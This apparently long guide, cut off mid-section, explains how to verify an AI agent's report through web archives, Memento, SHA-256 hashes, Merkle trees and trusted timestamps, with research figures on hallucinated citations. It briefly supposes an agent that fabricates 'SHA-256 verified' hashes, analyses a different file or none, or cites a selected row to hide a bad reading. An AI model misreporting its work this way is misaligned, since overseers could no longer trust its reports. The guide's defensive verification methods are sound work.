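A preprint's text can change after it is first posted. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, first appeared in December 2025, but its current text includes a comparison with articles from September 2026. A citation that gives only the title and first date could refer to the text with or without that comparison. Preprint servers number the versions of each paper, so adding the version number shows which text was used.

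A revision number identifies a text but doesn't prove its date. Programmers, for example, can put any date on a change to their code, so stronger evidence of when the change was made has to come from an outside timestamping service. All four identifiers come from the publisher. If the user has reason to doubt the publisher, or if the publisher has deleted the old version, the user needs a copy that someone else kept.

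### Finding an old version in an archive

Web archives store copies of web pages, called snapshots, with the date and time of capture. The largest public archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. A user can enter the guideline's address there and choose from a calendar of snapshots.

Programs can retrieve a past version of a web page through the Memento protocol, which Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson (2013) set out in *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States*. A program sends the page's address to a service called a TimeGate, with the target date in the Accept-Datetime header. The TimeGate selects a snapshot and redirects the program to it. The snapshot arrives with its own date in the Memento-Datetime header. The program can also request a TimeMap, which lists every snapshot in the archive's records.

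An archive can return a snapshot from a different date than the one requested. In one of the protocol's examples, a program asks for a page as of 20 March 2001 at 20:35 and receives a snapshot from 21 March at 20:36. If the page changed between those two times, the program would get the wrong version. Each archive decides whether to return the nearest snapshot or the nearest earlier one, and Van de Sompel and colleagues warn that the difference can be large because most archives have few snapshots of a page. It is safer to fetch the list of snapshots and choose one from each side of the requested date.

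For the invented guideline, suppose the list contains four snapshots from February and March 2026:

| Snapshot | Version on the page | Storage limit | Stated to be in force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 4 | −60 °C | 1 September 2024 |
| 27 February | 4 | −60 °C | 1 September 2024 |
| 2 March | 5 | −70 °C | 1 April 2026 |
| 9 March | 5 | −70 °C | 1 April 2026 |

The manager then works through these steps:

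1. Open the last snapshot before 3 March and the first one after it, and read the capture time on each. The protocol gives times in Greenwich Mean Time, so a snapshot from late evening in New York has the next day's date.
2. Compare the storage passage in the two snapshots, along with the version number and the date it takes effect. Here the snapshots of 2 and 9 March have the same text.
3. Check whether that version applied on the day in question. Version 5 did not, because it took effect on 1 April.
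4. Go back to the version before it, and compare at least two of its snapshots. Those of 10 and 27 February both contain version 4, with a limit of −60 °C.
5. Look for a separate amendment or a notice that changed the starting date.

Steps 1 and 2 establish which text was on the website around 3 March, and a manager who stopped there would wrongly confirm statement (a). The guideline in force that day required −60 °C. The agent quoted genuine words from a genuine document on the publisher's own website, and statement (a) is still false. (The freezer, if it really stayed at −80 °C, met both limits.)

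The manager's note should give the date of each snapshot, so that readers can see how much of the period the snapshots cover. It might read: "Version 4 was on the page on 10 and 27 February 2026, with the same storage passage both times. Version 5 was on the page on 2 and 9 March but did not take effect until 1 April. We found no separate amendment. Version 4 was therefore still in force on 3 March."

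### Gaps between snapshots and mixtures within them

Two identical snapshots do not prove that the page stayed the same in between. The publisher could have posted a wrong limit on 15 February and corrected it the next day, and neither of the February snapshots would contain it. More snapshots make it easier to catch a short-lived change, but only a complete record from the publisher, such as a numbered revision history, can show every change between them. The snapshots therefore justify only a note that the text was the same on the dates observed.

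A snapshot can also combine material from different times. An archive stores a page's text and its images as separate files, often on different days, and puts them together when someone opens the snapshot. The page shows one date at the top, which is the date of the main file.

Ainsworth and colleagues examined an archived weather forecast from 9 December 2004 with 128 embedded files, such as images and advertisements. The archive had captured the oldest file 1.8 months before the main page and the newest 8.1 years after it. The snapshot combined rain and cloud icons, captured ten hours after the page, with a satellite image of clear weather from nine months later, a combination that no visitor to the original site had seen.

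*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) found that at most 17.9% of the archived pages it studied were complete and contained only files that belonged together in time. Archives have changed their methods since, but they still store embedded files separately.

For a guideline, this matters if the storage limits are in an image or a PDF that the page links to. The manager should open that file separately and check its capture date. Suppose the archive captured the page on 27 February and the image on 5 April. If the image's Last-Modified header gives 10 January, the image already existed in that form when the archive captured the page. If it gives 1 March, this version of the image dates from after the page capture. Ainsworth and colleagues use this rule to sort embedded files, but it depends on the server's date being correct.

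Users should compare the words in two snapshots, not the stored files. Archives add banners, rewrite links and update their display software over the years, so a hash of an archived page can change even if nobody has altered the original copy. Aturban, Klein and Van de Sompel make this case in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*.

### How often cited pages change or disappear

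Older studies found that web pages often change after they are cited. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) found that over 75% of the web pages cited in scientific articles from 1997 to 2012 had changed in content since they were cited. *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2017) reported that up to 75% had changed to some degree within three years, and that an earlier study had found 13 to 22% of references no longer worked.

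Most of these changes probably did not affect the passage that the article relied on. Zhang measured how often a cited page stopped supporting a claim, which is closer to what a user of an AI report needs to know. In October 2026, Zhang refetched the 4,795 web addresses cited in AI answers from 2023 that experts had checked. An AI judge compared each claim with the passage that had supported it in 2023 and with the current page. Where the page was readable and the old passage had supported the claim, the current page no longer supported it in 5.8% of cases.

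That figure leaves out pages the program could not read. Of the addresses, 11.8% were dead, or 16.0% counting those that returned an error message or an unrelated page with a success code. Websites refused the program access to about another quarter, though many of those pages would open for a person.

When Zhang treated every reply with code 200 as the real page, the apparent rate of lost support rose from 5.8% to 21.9%, because this counted failed visits as changed pages. If a quotation is missing from a page today, the user should check that the page loaded properly before suspecting that the page was revised or the quotation invented.

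Individual pages can also change a lot even when the average change is small, so a user can't infer from a low average that the page behind an important claim has stayed the same. *Epistemic Substitution* compared 69 Grokipedia articles from November 2025 with the same articles in September 2026. The median length changed by only 0.7%, but the article on Islam grew from 20,688 to 34,458 words, and the article on the footballer Lionel Messi went from 427 citations to 193.

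### Addresses that may never have existed

When a link in an AI report fails, the page may have gone offline, or the model may have made up the address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to tell these cases apart by looking for archived copies. Their program requested each address and counted it as failed if the server returned an error or did not respond. It left out "access forbidden" replies, since many websites send these to any automated visitor. It then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine. The researchers classed an address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated (invented by the model) if it had none.

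The study covered two sets of addresses. The first came from answers to 100 research questions. The paper reports 53,090 addresses in this set, but the counts for the ten models it analysed add up to 23,269, so the larger number presumably includes models that the researchers excluded. Depending on the model, 5 to 18% of the addresses failed and 3 to 13% had no archived copy. The second set had 168,021 addresses from three models that answered questions in 32 fields. About 8% of these failed, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

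The researchers also released urlhealth, a free 83-line program that sorts web addresses into live, dead, likely hallucinated and unknown. They let three models use it to check and replace their own citations while answering 435 questions. The share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still failed.

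This is a large gain for little effort, and a user can run the same program without the agent. But between 10 and 20% of the addresses ended up as unknown, mostly because websites blocked the program. The experiment also measured only whether addresses worked, not whether the pages supported the claims.

### Testing the classification

An address with no archived copy may still have existed, because archives miss many pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that repeated crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021 captured, on average, 46% of the pages a crawler could have reached. About 27% of the addresses turned over each year, so a page could appear and vanish between two crawls.

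A direct test needs addresses that certainly existed. The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, had collected 5.4 million of them for a study of vanished pages from 2013 to 2023. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that its staff looked these up in the Wayback Machine. Of all the addresses, 26% no longer worked, made up of 16% with archived copies and 10% without. The method used by Rao and colleagues would have classed that 10% as invented, although the pages had been real.

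As a rough benchmark, about 38% of the dead pages in Pew's sample, all of which had once existed, had no copy. The table compares this figure with the share for four of the models.

| Source of the addresses | Failed | Share of failed addresses with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's real pages | 26% | 38% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 38% |
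| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 100% |

If archives cover the pages that models cite about as well as they covered Pew's, gaps in the archives could account for every address that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's agent supposedly invented. Gemini's research agent supposedly invented 13.3% of its addresses, and gaps would account for only about 3 percentage points of that, leaving about 10% of its addresses as likely inventions. None of GPT-4.1's roughly 18 failed addresses had an archived copy, which would be very unlikely if they had all been real.

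The assumption may favor the models too much, because they tend to cite pages that are easy to find with search engines, and archives probably cover those pages better than average. The Wayback Machine also had copies of almost all the dead pages from the last three years of Pew's general sample, but only because it had imported the collection from which Pew drew them.

Rao and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, partly because they left out addresses that returned "access forbidden". But when they opened a sample of 383 such addresses in a real browser, 99.7% were not dead, so this exclusion can have missed few invented addresses. A better reason to expect some undercounting is that some websites report success even for pages that do not exist. When Zhang requested pages with random names, 13.1% of the sites that replied reported success, and an invented address on such a site would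 be counted as live. The count can also be too high, because real pages without copies inflate it, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The result is therefore an estimate with no known bound in either direction.

If a single link fails, "no copy found" is a fairer description than "invented". Before concluding more, the user can search for the page's title, check the publisher's website for a new address and try a second archive.

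### Blocked archives and altered snapshots

Archives are losing access to some of the pages that people most often cite. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may fetch. In May 2026, Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* counted 382 news sites, 342 of them local, whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one program associated with the Internet Archive. The count in January was 241. Part of the increase may come from Nieman Lab checking additional sites and program names the second time. The Internet Archive also denies using one of the programs on the list.

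The publishers' main concern is that AI companies could take articles from the archive as training data without paying, though none had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened. With publishers blocking the archive, fewer news articles will have snapshots that readers can use to detect later changes. A missing snapshot is also even weaker evidence that an AI system made up the address, because the publisher may have blocked the archive.

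The archive itself can also change a snapshot. For years, Wikipedia's editors used Archive.today, a service with no connection to the Internet Archive, to preserve the pages they cited. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, describes the case against the service. In January 2026, Archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with requests. On 7 February, Wikipedia's editors opened a discussion about whether to keep linking to it. Many editors objected to removing the links because some sources survived nowhere else.

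On 18 February, editors presented evidence that the operator had altered archived pages by replacing an alias with the name of the blog's owner. Two days later, the discussion closed with a decision to remove the links, which numbered about 695,000 according to Ars Technica.

Nelson (2026), in *The Disintegration Loops*, calls Archive.today's changes to its saved pages the first known case of a major web archive maliciously altering its contents. Archive.today later restored the original wording in the example Nelson examined. Evidence of the change survived because an editor had saved the altered page in another archive, Megalodon, while it was still online. A reader with access only to Archive.today would have seen a false name one week and the right one later, and could not have told which was original.

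The known alterations to Archive.today snapshots came out of a personal dispute, so its snapshot of a storage guideline is probably genuine. Neither the agent nor the publisher controls a snapshot, but the operator of any archive can change what it displays. For an important claim, the manager should find the same passage in two archives with different operators.

The second archive needs to have captured the page directly from the publisher. Some snapshots are copies of another archive's snapshot and would repeat any alteration in it. Nelson passed one social media post through a chain of archives and found that each copy lost more of the original. The user can check where a snapshot came from by looking at the address under which the second archive filed the page. If that address belongs to another archive, the two snapshots count as one.

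## Cryptographic hashes: confirming that two files are the same

For statement (b), the laboratory manager needs to know whether the agent's readings.csv is the file that the publisher released. With 12,480 rows, the two copies are too long to compare by eye, but the manager can find out in seconds by comparing their hashes.

### What SHA-256 guarantees

Most publishers who provide hashes today use SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's standard. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, which programs display as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f, each worth four bits). NIST's *NSRL Test Data* gives the value for a file that contains only the letters "abc":

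ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad

A user can test a SHA-256 program on the three letters "abc", which should produce a hash beginning with ba7816bf. If the result begins with edeaaff3 instead, the program is probably fine, but the text editor has added an invisible line break after the "c".

NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that a good hash function should have:

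- **Collision resistance:** nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.
- **Preimage resistance:** given a randomly chosen hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- **Second preimage resistance:** given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.

For SHA-256, finding a preimage should take about 2²⁵⁶ trials, a number with 78 digits. Finding a second preimage takes fewer if the file is long, about 2²⁴³ for a file of half a megabyte. Finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ trials, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion trials a second, finding a collision would take about 10¹⁹ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

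Collisions are easier to find because the searcher can choose both files. Each new file's hash can match any earlier one, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files. With 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, a match therefore becomes likely after about 2¹²⁸ files, the square root of that number.

The property that protects the user depends on who might cheat. Once the publisher has released readings.csv and its hash, anyone who wants to pass off another file as the original needs a second preimage. But someone who prepares both files in advance needs only a collision. A dishonest author could send a reviewer one dataset with its hash and later present a different dataset that has the same hash.

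### Why MD5 and SHA-1 no longer suffice

Many websites still list hashes from two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published practical MD5 collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same hash. In 2017, Marc Stevens and colleagues produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This took about 2⁶³ computations, while a secure function with the same hash length should require about 2⁸⁰.

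In such an attack, the two files normally begin with the same content. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin showed that an attacker could instead choose two different texts and compute data to add to each so that their SHA-1 hashes matched. They estimated that renting the graphics processors for this would cost about $45,000.

NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, before anyone had published a collision. It acted on an earlier theoretical attack by Wang's group. In December 2022, NIST published a plan to end the remaining uses.

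An MD5 or SHA-1 hash still detects a damaged download, because random damage does not produce collisions. The collision attacks on these functions do not let an outsider replace a file that an honest publisher has already hashed, since that would take a second preimage. But a user can rarely be sure that everyone who contributed to the file was honest, and using SHA-256 instead takes no extra effort.

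SHA-256 processes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers test its strength by attacking versions with fewer. From 2013 until 2026, the longest version with a known collision attack had 31 steps. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) then presented one on 37 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made collisions practical for 35 steps. Finding an input that produces a given hash is much harder, and *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) describes doing so for at most 20 steps.

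AI is speeding up this research. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack weakened versions of SHA-3, a newer NIST standard with a different design, and of the encryption standard AES. The agents produced thirteen practical results for under $1,000 in model costs, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. One result was a collision for a version of SHA-3 with six rounds instead of the full 24, a public challenge that had gone unsolved for fifteen years.

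In early December 2026, *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) reported that security agencies were warning of new cryptographic breakthroughs. According to *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz), the weakness Anthropic had announced days earlier was theoretical and concerned a specialised form of encryption.

None of these results threatens the full SHA-256. Still, a record meant to last decades should name the hash function and come with the file, so that someone can hash the file again with a newer function. A cautious publisher can give both a SHA-256 and a SHA-3 hash. A forger would then have to find two files that collide under both functions, which is at least as hard as finding a collision under the stronger one.

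### The cost of shortening a hash

Reports and websites often print only the first few digits of a hash. Shortening a hash reduces its collision strength to half the number of bits that remain (Dang, 2012, *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*). Eight hexadecimal digits are 32 bits, so the collision strength is 16 bits, and finding two files that share the same eight digits takes about 65,000 trials.

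The figure for an even chance is slightly higher. Among *n* files, the probability that at least two share a shortened hash with *N* possible values is about

1 − e^(−n² / 2N)

With eight hexadecimal digits, *N* is 4,294,967,296. For 77,163 files, n² / 2N is 0.693, so the probability that at least two files share the same eight digits is one half. For other lengths, the table lists the number of files at which the probability is one half, along with the average number of trials needed to match one particular file.

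| Digits kept | Bits | Files for an even chance that two match | Trials to match one given file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 77,000 | 4.3 billion |
| 16 | 64 | 5.1 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 24 | 96 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 64 (all) | 256 | 4.0 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

If nobody has deliberately altered the file, comparing eight digits of the hash is usually enough to tell whether a download is intact, because a damaged file would match by chance only once in 4.3 billion cases. But a forger whose computer tries ten million variants a second would, on average, find a false file with the right eight digits in about seven minutes. The forger only has to vary something the reader will not notice, such as spaces at the ends of lines. Checking the first four and last four digits by eye gives no better protection, because that also compares only eight digits.

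### Checking statement (b)

The manager can check the file behind statement (b) in five steps:

1. Get the publisher's SHA-256 hash by a route that involves neither the agent nor the server that supplied the file. The hash may appear in the article that describes the data, or the publisher may confirm it by telephone.
2. Copy readings.csv from the agent's working folder to a computer that the agent cannot access. Downloading a new copy would only show that the new copy is genuine.
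3. Compute the hash there. The command is `sha256sum readings.csv` on Linux, `shasum -a 256 readings.csv` on a Mac and `Get-FileHash readings.csv` in Windows PowerShell.
4. Compare all 64 digits, preferably by pasting one hash into a text search for the other. Capital and small letters count as the same.
5. Open the file and count the rows, since a hash does not reveal how many there are.

Many publishers provide no hash, in which case the manager can download the file from the publisher's website and hash both copies. A match shows that the agent's file is the same as the one on the website today, which may be a later version than the one the agent was supposed to use.

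The agent's report may contain a line such as "SHA-256 verified", followed by 64 digits. The line is evidence only once someone recomputes the hash from the file, since the model could have made up the digits. Comparing them with the publisher's hash would expose made-up digits, but not an agent that copied the correct hash from the publisher's website and then analysed a different file, or none.

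The separate route in the first step protects against a compromised server. An intruder who can replace readings.csv on the publisher's website can usually replace the hash next to it too, and the manager would then find that the false file matches the false hash. If the publisher has signed the list of hashes, the intruder would also need the publisher's private key.

Web archives have the same weakness. In *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019) point out that whoever compromises an archive has probably compromised its hashes too. They therefore designed a system that computes its own hashes of archived pages and stores them in several independent archives. An intruder would have to alter all of these records to hide a change to one page.

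### Checking one row with a Merkle tree

An ordinary hash doesn't help much if someone has only part of a file. Suppose the agent's conclusion depends on a single temperature reading, and the manager wants to confirm that this row is in the published data without getting the other 12,479 rows. The publisher can make this possible with a Merkle tree.

The publisher hashes every row separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This turns 12,480 hashes into 6,240, then 3,120, and so on. If a level has an odd number, the last hash can move up unchanged. After 14 rounds, one hash remains, called the root, and the publisher releases it. For a file with only four rows, where H stands for the hash function, the calculation is:

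root = H( H( H(row 1), H(row 2) ), H( H(row 3), H(row 4) ) )

To check row 3 in this small file, a user needs the row itself, the hash of row 4 and the hash of the first pair. The user hashes row 3, combines the result with the hash of row 4, and then combines that with the hash of the first pair. If the final hash equals the published root, row 3 is in the file.

In the full file, the same check takes 14 neighbouring hashes, called siblings, one for each level and 448 bytes in total. A few rows near the end may need fewer. Only the root has to come from the publisher. The agent can supply the siblings itself, because it would have to break the hash function to find false siblings that lead a false row to the right root.

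The publisher has to build the tree beforehand, because a plain SHA-256 hash of the whole file cannot serve as its root. The tree should also mark row hashes and pair hashes differently, or someone could present two joined hashes as a row. The check covers only one row, so an agent trying to show that the freezer stayed cold could supply a genuine row with a reading of −80 °C and leave out the genuine row with −40 °C.

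Merkle trees also help find where two files differ. The user compares the roots, then the two hashes below them, and keeps following the branch that doesn't match. If one row has changed, the user reaches it in 14 steps.

### When the same content gives different hashes

A hash depends only on a file's bytes, so two files can contain the same information and still have unrelated hashes, usually for harmless reasons.

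| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Line endings | Windows programs often end a line with two characters where others use one, which adds at least 12,480 bytes to readings.csv |
| Text encoding | Some programs put three invisible bytes at the start of a file to mark it as UTF-8, a common encoding |
| Number formats | A spreadsheet opens −80.0 and saves it as −80 |
| Order of fields | {"probe": 4, "temp": −80} and {"temp": −80, "probe": 4} contain the same information |
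| Compression | A ZIP file records dates, so two ZIP files made from the same data can differ |

If the agent opened readings.csv in a spreadsheet and saved it, several of these changes could have happened at once. The manager should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to look further, starting with the sizes of the two files. A much smaller copy suggests an incomplete download. If the sizes are close, comparing the files line by line with a program will show whether any readings have changed.

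People who expect this problem can agree on a canonical format, which allows only one way to write the same data. For JSON, the format of the probe example above, a 2020 specification called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and specifies how programs write numbers. For readings.csv, the publisher might require one type of line ending, one column order and one decimal place. Both sides then convert their copies to the canonical format and compare the hashes.

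The conversion can also hide real differences. If the rules round temperatures to whole degrees, −79.6 and −80.4 both become −80. The manager should compare the hashes of the original files first, and convert the files only if the hashes differ. The manager's own computer should do the conversion, because the agent could change the data while converting it.

### Archived web pages

Web pages are harder to hash, because a single page can consist of dozens of files. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017), in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages*, set up their own web archive and tampered with its copy of a NASA page on carbon dioxide. When they changed the current level in the text from 406.31 to 270.31 parts per million, the hash of the page's main file changed. Altering a chart did not affect that hash, because the chart was a separate image file.

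A check of the whole page therefore has to include its images, scripts and style sheets. The advice to compare words instead of stored files is based on a 2023 *PLOS ONE* study, in which Aturban and colleagues tested whether whole-page hashes stay the same. They loaded each of 16,627 pages from 17 public archives 39 times and combined the hashes of each page's files in Merkle trees. They excluded as much as possible of the banners and rewritten links that archives add. The abstract gives the period as 442 days, but the dates in the methods, 16 November 2017 to 11 January 2019, span 422.

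Of these pages, 88.45% produced more than one hash. About 40% had already done so by the second download. About one page in six (2,670) produced a new hash all 39 times. Only 1,920 pages had the same hash throughout.

The researchers traced many of the changes to ordinary causes. Scripts on some pages picked a random image on each visit. A service used by one archive rewrote email addresses to protect them from spam. In other cases, when a missing image was requested, the Internet Archive fetched it from the live web, so checking a page changed it. An auditor who saw only that the hash had changed could not have distinguished any of these from tampering.

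Archives have updated their software since then, so the percentages may be different now. In 2020 an international association of web archives recommended that its members switch to a newer program for displaying pages. The Internet Archive upgraded its system and could again display CNN front pages that had failed to load properly for years. Such repairs also change the hash of the whole page. Most web pages still contain the scripts that caused many of the differences.

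For a single file, such as a PDF of the storage guideline, the manager can avoid most of these problems by hashing the raw download, which is the file as the archive received it. In the Wayback Machine and many other archives, the manager can get this version by adding "id_" after the timestamp in the snapshot's address. For a web page, the raw download can be used to check the main text but not the images.

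Some archives do not offer raw downloads, and the anti-spam service altered email addresses even in raw downloads. The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its stored files, but it computes them on the data as received, so two captures of an identical page have different hashes if only one arrived compressed.

### Hiding a value behind a hash

Replacing a value with its SHA-256 hash doesn't conceal it if someone can hash every possible value, though people sometimes use SHA-256 this way because nobody can run it backwards. Suppose the laboratory replaces each six-digit sample number in a public file with its hash. Anyone with a laptop can hash all million possible numbers in about a second and look up which one produced each hash.

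Preimage resistance, which NIST defines for a randomly chosen hash, offers no protection if someone can list and try all the likely inputs. Dates of birth, names and temperature readings are easy to guess this way.

To prevent such guessing, the laboratory generates a random value of 256 bits, joins it to the sample number and hashes the two together. A guesser would then have to try each possible number with each of 2²⁵⁶ random values. To reveal the number later, the laboratory releases it with the random value, and anyone can recompute the hash. Collision resistance prevents the laboratory from switching to another number in the meantime.

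The random value must stay secret until then. If the file lists it next to the hash, an attacker can include it in each guess and again needs only a million trials per sample.

The same method works for a commitment, a published hash that fixes content its owner can reveal later. For statement (c), the agent could publish a hash of its analysis plan before it opens the data. A short plan such as "compare the mean temperature before and after midnight" is easy to guess, so the agent should add a random value to it before hashing if the plan must stay secret. Anyone checking when the hash was published needs an external timestamp.

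Merkle trees need the same protection if the data are confidential. One of the 14 sibling hashes in a check is the hash of the neighbouring row, and a user could work out that row's contents by hashing likely times and temperatures. The publisher can prevent this by including a different random value in each row before hashing it.

### What a match leaves open

If the manager's comparison for statement (b) succeeds, the agent's folder contains an exact copy of the published file. The readings in it may still be wrong, for example if a faulty probe recorded every temperature five degrees too low.

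A match also doesn't show who made the file or when, because anyone can compute a hash at any time. It doesn't show that the agent used the whole file either. The agent could have taken its figures from a summary on another website and downloaded readings.csv afterwards, or analysed only the first thousand rows.

The manager can test this last point by running the agent's analysis code on the file. If the code produces the figures in the report, they follow from the published data, whatever the agent did at the time. If it produces different figures, the manager should check whether the code uses random numbers before drawing a conclusion. A signed record that includes the input's hash can provide further evidence of what the agent's software processed during the original run.

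US courts also treat whether a copy matches the original as a separate question from whether its content is true. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, a party can authenticate data copied from a device or file without calling a witness to testify about the copying. Instead, a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification has confirmed the copy. Hashes appear only in the official committee note to the rule, which describes comparing them as the ordinary method. The other side can still object on other grounds, for example that the evidence is hearsay or that someone else created the file.

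## External timestamps: showing that something existed by a given time

In statement (c), the laboratory's agent reports that it fixed its analysis plan before it saw the data. A hash fixes the plan's content but not its date, so the manager also needs to know when the plan existed. The file's date and the agent's log are weak evidence of this, because both take the time from the computer that the agent runs on, and whoever operates that computer can set its clock. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* calls changing the date stamp on a file "trivial".

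Git, the program that most programmers use to track changes to code, has the same weakness. It stores two dates with each saved change, or commit. By default it takes both from the user's computer, but the user can set one with a command such as `git commit --date="2026-03-02 09:14"` and the other with an environment variable. If the agent keeps its plan in Git, a commit dated before the data release is weak evidence that the plan came first. The time when an outside host such as GitHub received the commit is better evidence, because the user cannot set it.

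Some AI researchers rely on timestamps from their own records and say so. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) calls its predictions "pre-registered" but explains that the hashes and times come from the project's own records. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) calls such records a "local prospective lock" and reserves "preregistration" for public records held by a third party. The second usage is clearer, since most readers will assume that someone outside the project can confirm a preregistration's date.

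### From notebooks to newspapers

To prove the date of an idea, an inventor can write it in a bound notebook with numbered pages and have a notary stamp the notebook regularly. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes an equivalent for digital files, which people can change without leaving a trace. The customer sends only a hash of the document to a service, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The service doesn't see the document or need to store anything, whereas one that kept dated copies would see its customers' secrets and might lose or damage the copies.

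A dishonest timestamping service could still sign a false date. One defence is to link the certificates, so that each contains information from the one before. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into a chain when other customers already hold the later certificates. A second defence needs no central service. The document's hash selects *k* users at random, who must all sign the time. If a share *p* of users would lie, a forger needs on average (1/*p*)ᵏ attempts to find a hash that selects only liars. With one user in ten dishonest and 20 signers, that is 10²⁰ attempts.

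In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta used Merkle trees to cover many documents with a single hash. They suggested printing that hash in a newspaper, because many libraries keep newspapers on microfilm and nobody could alter all the copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the 1991 scheme since 1995 and was still printing its hashes in the *New York Times* in 2018.

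### A signed time from an authority

The usual standard for signed timestamps is RFC 3161, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. It has no chain and relies on a trusted time-stamping authority. To get a timestamp for the plan, the agent or the manager goes through these steps:

1. Hash the plan.
2. Send the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and a nonce, which is a large random number used only once. The request should also ask for the authority's certificate.
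3. Receive a token. It contains the hash, the nonce, the time and a serial number, and the authority has signed all of it.
4. Check that the hash and nonce in the token are the same as those in the request. A matching nonce rules out an old reply that someone intercepted and sent again.
5. Check the signature with the public key in the certificate. The certificate must come from an issuer that the user trusts, reserve the key for timestamping and not have been revoked.
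6. Keep the plan, the token and the certificates together.

The free program OpenSSL can do most of this. The command `openssl ts -query -data plan.txt -sha256 -cert -out plan.tsq` prepares the request, and `openssl ts -verify` checks the token. Anyone who later receives the plan and token can recheck the hash, signature and certificate without contacting the agent.

The token gives the time in UTC and can include a margin of error. If it shows 09:14:00 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created it between 09:13:59 and 09:14:01. You can normally tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their margins. With one-second margins, tokens showing 09:14:00 and 09:14:01 could have been created in either order.

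### An entry in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps uses Bitcoin's public ledger in place of an authority's signature. Computers around the world keep copies of this ledger, and others, called miners, compete to add a new block of transactions about every ten minutes. Each block starts with an 80-byte header, which includes a time and a hash that covers all the block's transactions. Peter Todd, who developed OpenTimestamps, describes how it works:

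1. The program hashes the plan on the user's computer, adds a random value and hashes the result again, so the servers never see the plan's own hash.
2. It sends the new hash to public servers, which combine everything they receive within a second into a Merkle tree.
3. About a second later, the program saves a small file, plan.txt.ots. So far this contains only the servers' promise to finish the job.
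4. The servers put one hash that covers all the waiting requests into a Bitcoin transaction. After a few hours, the user runs `ots upgrade plan.txt.ots` to add the hashes that connect the plan to a block.
5. To check the timestamp, `ots verify plan.txt.ots` recalculates every hash from the plan to the block header and compares the result with the user's own copy of the ledger.

The servers can't forge a finished timestamp, although they can lose one before it is finished. A user without a copy of the ledger can look up the block on a website, but then has to trust the website.

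The time in the header is only approximate because the miner sets it. Todd expects it to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. To allow for miners who backdate blocks, *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) proposes taking the latest time among several consecutive blocks and adding two hours. If half the mining power were dishonest, the chance that an honest miner produced at least one of seven blocks would be 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99%.

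Another developer, Tom Harding, objected that dishonest miners could take as long as they liked to build a separate chain of blocks. Todd agreed that the formula does not cover this, but pointed out that software following the main chain would reject those blocks. Users should therefore never accept a block header supplied with the timestamp.

### A public append-only log

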